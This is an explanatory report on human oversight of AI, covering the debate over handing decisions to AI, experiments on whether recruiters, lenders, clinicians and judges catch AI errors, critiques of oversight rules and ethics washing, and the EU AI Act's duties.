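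Supporters of handing control to AI argue that once it can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, they say people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". But Amodei had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

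Executives at rival companies had publicly opposed the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the expectation that people will surrender agency "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that only some of the people who expect this think it is good.

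Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He described his view on letting AI complete tasks as mixed. More autonomy would save many lives, he wrote, but society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems and to slow some uses that threaten jobs.

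*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans. Axios stood by its story.

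The reply did not convince everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that.

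The evidence for what Anthropic's employees believe is mostly anonymous, and Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei's remarks are on the record, and most concern particular tasks, but one fits less well with his distinction between such tasks and governing. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is much closer to governing than driving a car is, although he presented this only as one possibility and said the systems' judgments might derive from human values.

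The public positions on AI governing society are close. Altman, too, has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". It is harder to tell a task from an act of government. An AI system that forecasts demand for hospital beds performs a task. If it also recommended postponing operations, it would be weighing some patients' pain against the risk of turning others away, and the minister would still have to sign the order. But if she signed every order because she could no longer follow the reasoning, the system would in effect be making the decision, although nobody had agreed to hand it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest worry, in remarks that Castro quotes, is similar but on a larger scale: that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

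## Whether human overseers catch AI errors

An overseer reduces errors only if she corrects more of a system's mistakes than she adds by overruling its correct outputs. Researchers have tested how well recruiters, lenders, doctors and judges do this, and the results differ widely.

### Recruiters and lenders

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. To collect real outcomes to predict, the researchers first asked more than 500 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The participants also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much of it to pay back.

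The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. "Generic" models used gender and nationality among other details, while "fair" models left those two out. The generic models gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI help, a third saw a fair model's grades and a third saw a generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

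The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest possible gap, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Public summaries of the study give different impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) called them "just as likely to follow" an AI whether or not it was fair. Both descriptions are consistent with the 55% figure, but a reader of only the later summary might think overseers obey a biased AI. Gaudeul and colleagues interpreted the result as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias.

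Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. According to the full report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 units on a loan of 100 and would have got back 120 by following its advice. Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and having AI did not improve their choices. The AI's advantage may be somewhat inflated because the researchers did not test it on a separate group of people.

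The AI still changed who was successful. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. According to the 2024 paper, it also turned the preference for women into a preference for men. The 2025 report makes a milder claim, that the generic AI reduced the overall bias against men and produced a bias against women among male professionals. The overseers therefore ignored useful advice and also failed to stop some of the discrimination.

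The professionals also had little insight into their own decisions. Those with the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair as the others rated theirs, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

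### Equally qualified applicants

People followed AI much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people online to choose candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and had usable data from 528 of them. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which he was picked, so the remaining trials all had two picks of one race and one of the other.

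The researchers made up the AI recommendations. In the "moderate" condition, they favoured one race about as often as real language models had in a separate test. In the "severe" condition, they recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The table gives the researchers' estimates for high-status jobs, and the results for low-status jobs were similar.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
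|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly and resisted the severely biased one only a little. But the CVs gave them no reason to reject any particular recommendation, and following the software is a reasonable way to choose between equally good candidates. The bias showed only across many decisions, and each participant made just four, one of them with severely biased advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers pass on bias they cannot see than that they overlook visible errors.

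Taking an implicit association test beforehand may have reduced the effect. The test, which some employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people associate groups with certain ideas, in this case racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype. This evidence is weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices either.

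Among participants who said the AI's recommendations were not important to them, severe bias shifted choices by an average of 4 percentage points when it followed the usual stereotype and 49 points when it went against it. These participants may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the unfamiliar one.

The European and American experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group mostly ignored the AI and the other copied it. The European professionals knew how their AI treated gender and nationality, and earned more if they chose well. The Americans came from the general public, received a fixed payment and did not know the experiment was about bias.

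### Doctors reading knee scans

Neither hiring experiment gave the overseers clear errors to catch. A medical scan does, because a ligament is either torn or intact.

Researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI showed its diagnosis and its confidence level. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect diagnoses by the AI and told them not to rely on it completely.

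With AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Specialists in sports medicine improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, and clinicians without training in that field from 79.0% to 95.5%. The clinicians still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, a clinician who had answered correctly without AI answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

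It is easy to misread the 45.5% as the share of cases in which AI misled the clinicians. It is a share of the few errors that remained. The AI misled clinicians in 1.7% of all readings and corrected them in 10.4%. The researchers' breakdown also makes it possible to work out how many of the AI's own errors the clinicians caught:

| Share of all readings with AI | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
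|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| AI wrong | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings, and the clinicians gave the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those cases. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Overall, clinicians with AI were wrong in 3.6% of readings, less than half the error rate of the AI alone. They were effective overseers, although automation bias may explain nearly half of their remaining errors.

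Wrong advice did some harm. When the AI was wrong and clinicians had been right without it, they switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Some of these switches may have been due to chance, since people who read the same scan twice do not always give the same answer. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, which its advice is unlikely to explain. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them.

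When the AI was less certain, it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. The researchers proposed hiding its diagnosis in those cases and letting the clinicians decide alone. They estimated from the answers they already had that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test it in a new round. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues explored a similar strategy of withholding some predictions from clinicians. They were also concerned about fairness, because predictions can be less accurate for some groups of patients.

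In the knee experiment, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the AI made mistakes fairly often. Doctors may stay more alert when the AI misdiagnoses 1 in 11 scans than when it misdiagnoses 1 in 500.

### When people and AI do better together

The clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments reported between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

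The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

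The clinicians without sports medicine training do not fit this pattern. They were much less accurate than the AI on their own, but with its help they were more accurate than the AI alone. Seeing how confident the AI was may have helped them, although Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence displays nor explanations made a significant difference on average.

AI has improved greatly since mid-2023 and now outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, human reviewers will make the results worse in more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects this to the "irony of automation", an old observation that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. The cases that most need a person are rare or require great skill, and someone who usually leaves the work to a machine is least prepared for them.

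### Outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias, because many participants have no reason to check the AI carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who often try to finish tasks quickly, on questions they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing such tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, and professionals with a backlog of cases may also have reason to hurry.

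Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from American courts, where software estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on an experiment that randomly selected the cases in which a judge received the software's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate, although the language model dates from 2024 or earlier and a current one might do better.

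The effect of such tools can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 2018 in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The American hiring experiment took 25 minutes, which is too short to detect such a change. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

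Overseers who do disagree with a system may still make the outcome worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews evidence that American judges frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. But Green also cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that helps them decide which families to investigate.

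### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people cannot reliably do what the rules require of them.

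Green also argues that the rules do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Although the court was worried about the program's errors and biases and about the defendant's right to a fair process, it allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

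The rules can also shift blame to the people who operate a system, making them a "moral crumple zone". Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to deploy it.

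Better overseers would not remove this objection. If a city should not use facial recognition on its residents at all, an officer who caught every false match would only make the practice easier to defend.

Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show in a written report that the system does not violate fundamental rights, that it suits the decision, and that rigorous tests have found it accurate and fair. The agency would also need evidence that its planned human oversight works. It would publish the report and could not use the system until the report passed a public review.

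Under this proposal, an algorithm would play a smaller role the more a decision depends on individual circumstances and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. For a routine prediction by a well-tested system, people might only supervise, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

The knee experiment counts against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, but it supports the proposal to test oversight in advance. The researchers tested the clinicians and the AI together, and found that oversight worked well overall but poorly where the AI was uncertain. A European employer would have learned from a similar test that its recruiters were making poor use of the AI's advice and passing on some of its bias.

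Such tests take a lot of work. The 40 clinicians had to read 16,000 scans between them. And while an agency prepares its tests, officials who may be biased or careless keep making decisions without the algorithm. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that better-designed software could make people better overseers. Green agrees that some improvement is likely but considers its size an open question. For example, the software could ask a recruiter for her own decision before showing her the score. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises research which found that this step reduces over-reliance, but that people like and trust software more without it. Employers who let their staff choose between the two designs would probably lose the benefit.

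Software can also make it easier to correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more positive attitude to AI.

Explanations are a less promising remedy, although many of the policies Green examined rely on them. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

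*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers train by practising on cases the system is known to get wrong. But Green argues that training can reduce automation bias, not eliminate it. The knee experiment is consistent with this, since the AI still sometimes misled clinicians who had seen examples of its mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that tedious checking can tire people and that long, complex outputs can overload them. It suggests measuring the quality of oversight while people work, so that an organisation can notice when they stop paying attention. These risks make limits on workload sensible, but the two hiring experiments and the knee experiment did not vary how much time people had, so they cannot show where to set the limits.

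Holding overseers accountable may also help, as the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But an overseer's own incentives can work against this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overruling a system should not harm the career of someone with caseload targets. The European professionals who put their employer's interests first would probably need their employer to tell them that it wanted fair decisions even at some cost. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend checking overseers' decisions for bias and giving overseers data on their performance.

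Another argument for human oversight is that human decisions have value apart from their accuracy. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues do not want to remove people from hiring, because people are flexible, can be held accountable and have moral judgement. Green agrees that decisions about individuals require human judgement when they involve ethics and context. An experiment that only counts errors cannot refute this argument. But an employer that tells a regulator its reviewers are there to catch errors still needs evidence that they do, as Green demands.

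## Why agreement on a principle does not settle what to do

Most large companies have not said publicly that they have a policy on human oversight of AI, let alone shown that their oversight works. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Of these, 43.7% report an AI strategy or guidelines and 40% say that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems.

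The researchers collected annual reports, web pages and policies, and had a language model use them to fill in a questionnaire about each company. The model was to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The 12.4% therefore measures what companies disclose. Some of the others may oversee their systems carefully without disclosing it, and some companies with a published policy may ignore it.

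The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares large companies, looked more closely at 200 technology companies. Its researchers also rely on public documents and let companies point to further public evidence before finalising the results. The table gives the counts from the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

| What the company has made public | Companies, out of 200 |
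|---|---|
| Ethical principles for AI | 77 |
| Respect for human rights as part of those principles | 41 |
| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of a comprehensive assessment of how its AI affects human rights | 0 |

The last row sets a demanding standard. Microsoft came closest, with an outside assessment of the technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

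The numbers fall as the commitments become more concrete, but the decline alone does not show why. Companies might not know what the principles require, might not want to apply them, or might lack the staff to do so.

### Vague principles that conflict

One explanation is that the principles don't specify what to do. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) point out in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that an engineer who knows human oversight matters still doesn't know what form it should take, who should do it or at which stage. Papademas and colleagues note that a member of the EU's expert group called the group's own guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague".

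The requirements can also conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum give the example of audit logs, which improve accountability but put privacy at risk. A log of every recruiter's decisions would help a court reconstruct a rejection, but it would also let the employer track how fast each recruiter works. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and groups the reasons why guidelines fail to change practice into five areas: guidelines are abstract, values are hard to choose between and reconcile, success is hard to measure, the work is split among many teams, and too few people inside organisations argue for the guidelines or are accountable for them.

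The gap between principles and practice persists despite plentiful detailed guidance, which suggests that vagueness is not its main cause. The OECD's catalogue of 938 tools has more for transparency than for any other aim, although relatively few for explainability. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) had already listed an overabundance of tools as one of five explanations for the gap.

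*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how a startup turned general rules into tasks. The startup makes training and support software for industry, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. The researchers condensed the parts of the EU AI Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight of the startup's staff, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes working out how to meet these requirements.

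They found something to do for all 14, and some of the work was welcome. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which the developers already wanted for tracing errors that customers reported. But they expected technical documentation and formal risk management to take a lot of effort and achieve little, because they thought these mainly served auditors. Clearer wording would have helped with the rules on data, which the team struggled to apply because it used other companies' models instead of training its own, but it would not have changed the developers' minds about documentation and risk management.

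The case involved one small company that had chosen to prepare for rules that did not yet cover its products, and Jarvers had a professional interest in the workshop's success. Still, the case suggests that people can resolve much of the vagueness if someone gives them time, but that they may then do the work half-heartedly if they see no point in it.

### The comparison with medicine

Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices, yet these do influence how doctors behave. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that medicine has four things which AI development lacks:

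- **Common aims.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put her interests first. AI developers usually work for companies whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect.
- **A professional history.** Doctors inherit a long tradition of codes and debates about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
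- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and other established ways to apply principles to a particular case.
- **Enforceable duties.** A doctor who seriously breaches her duties can lose her licence or face a lawsuit.

More detailed guidance may not be enough, because the engineer who builds a hiring model has no professional duty to put the applicant first and no licence to lose if she treats the applicant badly. There are also hundreds of tools but still a lack of proven methods. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that researchers have seldom tested the tools in real development teams.

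The comparison may make medicine look better than it is, since hospitals and drug companies have commercial interests too. Medicine also took a long time to develop its enforceable duties, so AI ethics may be at an earlier stage. Some of the four conditions can change faster than others. A parliament can create a legal duty within a few years, but it cannot create a professional tradition by passing a law.

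### Ethics washing and humanwashing

A less charitable explanation is that companies have more to gain from endorsing principles than from carrying them out. Publishing principles costs little and may please customers, investors and regulators, while carrying them out takes staff time and can delay a profitable product. Critics call it *ethics washing* when an organisation adopts ethical commitments without changing its priorities or practices.

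This can happen without anyone lying. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of Schiff and colleagues' paper, stresses that an organisation is a collection of groups with different incentives. The people who write the principles may be sincere, but the sales team still has to meet its targets.

According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), a coalition of investors began pressing 44 technology companies to publish AI principles in 2022, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. Among 100 companies the Alliance had followed since 2020, only one had added principles by 2021, but another 15 had by early 2023. Some companies said privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. But the Alliance convened the coalition, so it was reporting on its own initiative, and growing public interest in AI may also have influenced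 the companies.

From 2024 the investors also asked how companies put their principles into practice, but learned much less. The Alliance found that these details "remain elusive". Ethics washing could explain this, but even a well-meaning company needs longer to build a working procedure than to write a principle. One exception is the software company SAP, which the Alliance presents as an example of good practice. SAP puts all its AI projects through a mandatory ethics assessment, has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, and declines projects that fall short.

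The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow an AI governance framework that the law backs. About 13% of the companies in their data name a formal framework that they follow, and over half of those name the EU AI Act, though nearly half operate outside the EU. The conclusion is plausible, but a company that names a law may not comply with it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar charge about human oversight, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. The phrase fits remotely controlled machines, where a person receives sensor readings and sends instructions back. When software helps to decide on a job application, there is usually no such way to send instructions back, so the phrase can suggest more control than anyone has.

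*Humanwashing* also argues that the law encourages claims that a human is in the loop, because some GDPR rights apply only to fully automated decisions, though a token human check is not enough to avoid them. The paper presents an argument but no data of its own, and it calls for research into how often people overrule AI in practice. In the meantime, it suggests that anyone who hears that a human is in the loop should ask what effect that person has on decisions and what evidence there is of it.

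### A gap among people who care

Ethics washing does not fully explain the gap between principles and practice. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees worked in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. Many were sincerely committed to the cause, yet ethical concerns still got lost. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four moments when this can happen, and the last column of the table applies them to hiring.

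| Moment | How a concern gets lost | From the interviews | In hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | An investigator who looked for patterns in visa and travel records had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling | An engineer treats career gaps as a useful predictor and never thinks of maternity leave |
| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | A specialist in software for rating supply chains said that "we still need to drive revenue first" | A manager decides that filling posts quickly matters more than checking scores |
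| Action | Those who care lack the means, or leave it to others | The developer of a tool to detect forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its future users, but had no funding for it | A recruiter doubts a score but has no power to change it |
| Materialisation (building it into the system) | It never reaches the finished system, or does not last | Some tools fell out of use after staff left | An update to the software removes the review step |

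Each loss needs a different remedy. Ethics training might help the engineer who never thought of maternity leave, though it would not help the recruiter who already has doubts but lacks the power to act on them.

Interviewees who shared the aim of helping victims also made opposite choices. One designed a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation, assuming that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. To avoid leaving data that could expose a victim, the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses and resets after two hours of inactivity. Another, who works with intelligence from the dark web, wanted to use as much data as possible because it could lead to a victim's rescue, and said that privacy should not stand in the way when people are being exploited.

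So a gap can arise without ethics washing. The interviews also suggest that common aims, the first of Mittelstadt's conditions, are not enough on their own. Clear duties and resources seem to have helped more. One researcher's unit had a mandate to protect victims, so the researcher could refuse to give their data to the police. A team at a research institute had time to consider whether its tool for screening workers should collect photographs. Frontline staff wanted them, but the team decided that the risk to workers was too great.

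This does not clear large companies of the charge, because money mattered even in non-profit work. One interviewee said that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor, not the beneficiary. Another complained that people use words like "accountability" to get funding, which is close to ethics washing without a profit motive. The study is small and relies on what people said about their own work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview any survivors or watch anyone build a system.

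### Time, authority and skill

Another explanation is that the people who should carry out the principles cannot do so. In *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2026) used 22 expert interviews from 2023 to study how the BBC, the British public broadcaster, applied its own AI principles. Departments interpreted transparency and explainability differently, and it was often unclear who was responsible for what. The BBC's British services depend mainly on public funding, so commercial gain is a less obvious explanation there than at a software company. But the interviews are more than three years old, and the BBC may have settled some of these questions since.

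At the startup too, seven of the eight participants agreed after the workshop that AI governance competes with improving the product for limited time and resources. Company size also seems to matter. In data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 16.4% of companies worth at least $50 billion report having independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest companies. Large companies can afford more specialists, but they also face more scrutiny and may simply publish more.

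Papademas and colleagues found that educational tools, such as courses and guides, were the rarest type in the OECD's catalogue. Most of the tools require someone who already has the skill to use them.

But a shortage of time is often somebody's decision. A large employer that gives its recruiters two minutes for each file has chosen not to give them five. The employer's incentives cause the shortage, so training the recruiters would not fix it. The developer with the unfunded project had no such choice. To tell the two situations apart, one has to ask who could have provided the time and what they would have given up to do so.

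### Whether "gap" is the right word

All these explanations assume that a principle comes first and that practice then falls short of it. Ruster and Davis (2025) disagree in *The Gaps that Never Were*. They argue that talk of bridging a gap implies that principles and practices are separate, that people move from one to the other in a straight line, and that neither changes along the way. The three startups they studied, all actively working on their principles, instead revised principles and practices together, and their values shifted with time and circumstances.

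An employer that uses software to score job applicants might at first take human oversight to mean that recruiters check every score. After a month, it might learn that the software works well for most applicants but badly for those who trained abroad. It would then take oversight to mean reviewing those applicants thoroughly, a requirement nobody could have written into the principle at the start.

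An employer could defend almost anything this way. If oversight means whatever the employer comes to do in its name, then a recruiter who clicks "approve" 300 times a day is overseeing the software. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* suggests a way to distinguish learning how to apply a principle from weakening it. Some narrowing is inevitable, because nobody can act on everything a principle might mean, but it can be judged by how reversible it is and how well it responds to complaints from outsiders. An employer that changed its review after rejected applicants complained would pass this test, while one that gave them nobody to complain to would fail.

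Ruster and Davis's account fits organisations that are trying to work out what their principles mean. It explains less about a company that publishes principles and then does nothing to apply them, a case the word "gap" describes well enough.

### One principle, two employers

The startup's plan shows how easily an effort to apply a principle can stop at paperwork. To address human oversight, the team planned to document its existing review steps with screenshots and diagrams, and to design warnings about automation bias. It did not plan to test whether users catch the software's mistakes. The plan may be reasonable for a product the law does not treat as high-risk, but it would not be enough for a system that rejects job applicants.

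Suppose two employers each receive 1,000 applications a month and use the same software, which recommends rejecting 600 of them. Both have promised to "ensure human oversight".

| Element | First employer | Second employer | Choice the principle leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named role | A senior recruiter with no targets for filling posts | The hiring manager, who wants the post filled | Who oversees, and who oversees them |
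| Time budget | 20 hours a month, or 5 minutes for each of 240 files | 2.5 hours a month, or 15 seconds for each of 600 files | How much to spend, and whether to read every file |
| Power | Can send an applicant to interview or suspend the software | Can add a comment to the file | Whether an objection changes anything |
| Test | 100 planted files every three months, half of them with a mistake | A log of which files someone opened | What counts as success |
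| Threshold | Catches at least 35 of 50 mistakes and overturns at most 3 of 50 sound rejections | Opens every file | How many errors to accept, and what happens if the overseer makes more |

Both employers could publish a policy stating that a person oversees the software, and both would then count towards the 12.4%.

Someone who thinks every applicant deserves a hearing could object to the first employer's choices too. Reading all 600 files for five minutes each would take 50 hours. The employer pays for 20 hours, so the recruiter reads the 200 files closest to the cut-off and 40 others chosen at random, and 360 people are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The second employer can at least say that a person opened every file.

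The planted files test whether the recruiter notices errors in the record, but not whether the software underrates people with career breaks. To find that out, the employer could interview a random sample of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers how the software scored them. That would cost more, and the employer has to decide whether the answer is worth the extra cost.

The threshold depends on a value judgement. If one in ten of the recommended rejections is wrong and the recruiter catches 70% of those, she reduces the number of errors only if she overturns fewer than 7.8% of the sound rejections, which gives the limit of 3 in 50. But if the employer considers losing a suitable applicant three times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, she could overturn up to 23% of sound rejections, or 11 in 50, and still do more good than harm.

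Test results also depend partly on chance, so a recruiter who catches 35 of 50 planted mistakes might have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%. If the employer wants to be confident that she catches at least 70%, it should require about 42 of 50, or test her on more planted mistakes.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens if she falls short. The first employer could commit in advance to stop sending rejections on the software's advice until it has given her more time or a better screen. If it waited until it had the results, it could lower the threshold to a number she had already reached.

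## What happened when the principles became legal duties

An employer can lower its own threshold when nobody outside the company has set one. Legislators can take some of these choices away, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest attempt so far. New York City began enforcing a much narrower law on hiring software in July 2023. California, New York State and the EU have since put duties on the companies that build the most capable models.

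### From the provider to the rejected applicant

Apart from its bans, the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The duties form a chain from the company that builds a system to the person it affects.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who gets the information | What limits it |
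|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and automatic logging | Provider | Authorities that ask | The provider of a hiring system checks its own compliance |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | Results for particular groups only "when appropriate" |
| Competent, trained overseers with authority | Deployer | – | No minimum time or training |
| Notice that a system helps to make decisions | Deployer | The affected person | No reasons required |
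| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers | The national regulator | Most private employers are exempt |
| Explanation of a decision | Deployer | An affected person who asks | Only the "main elements" |

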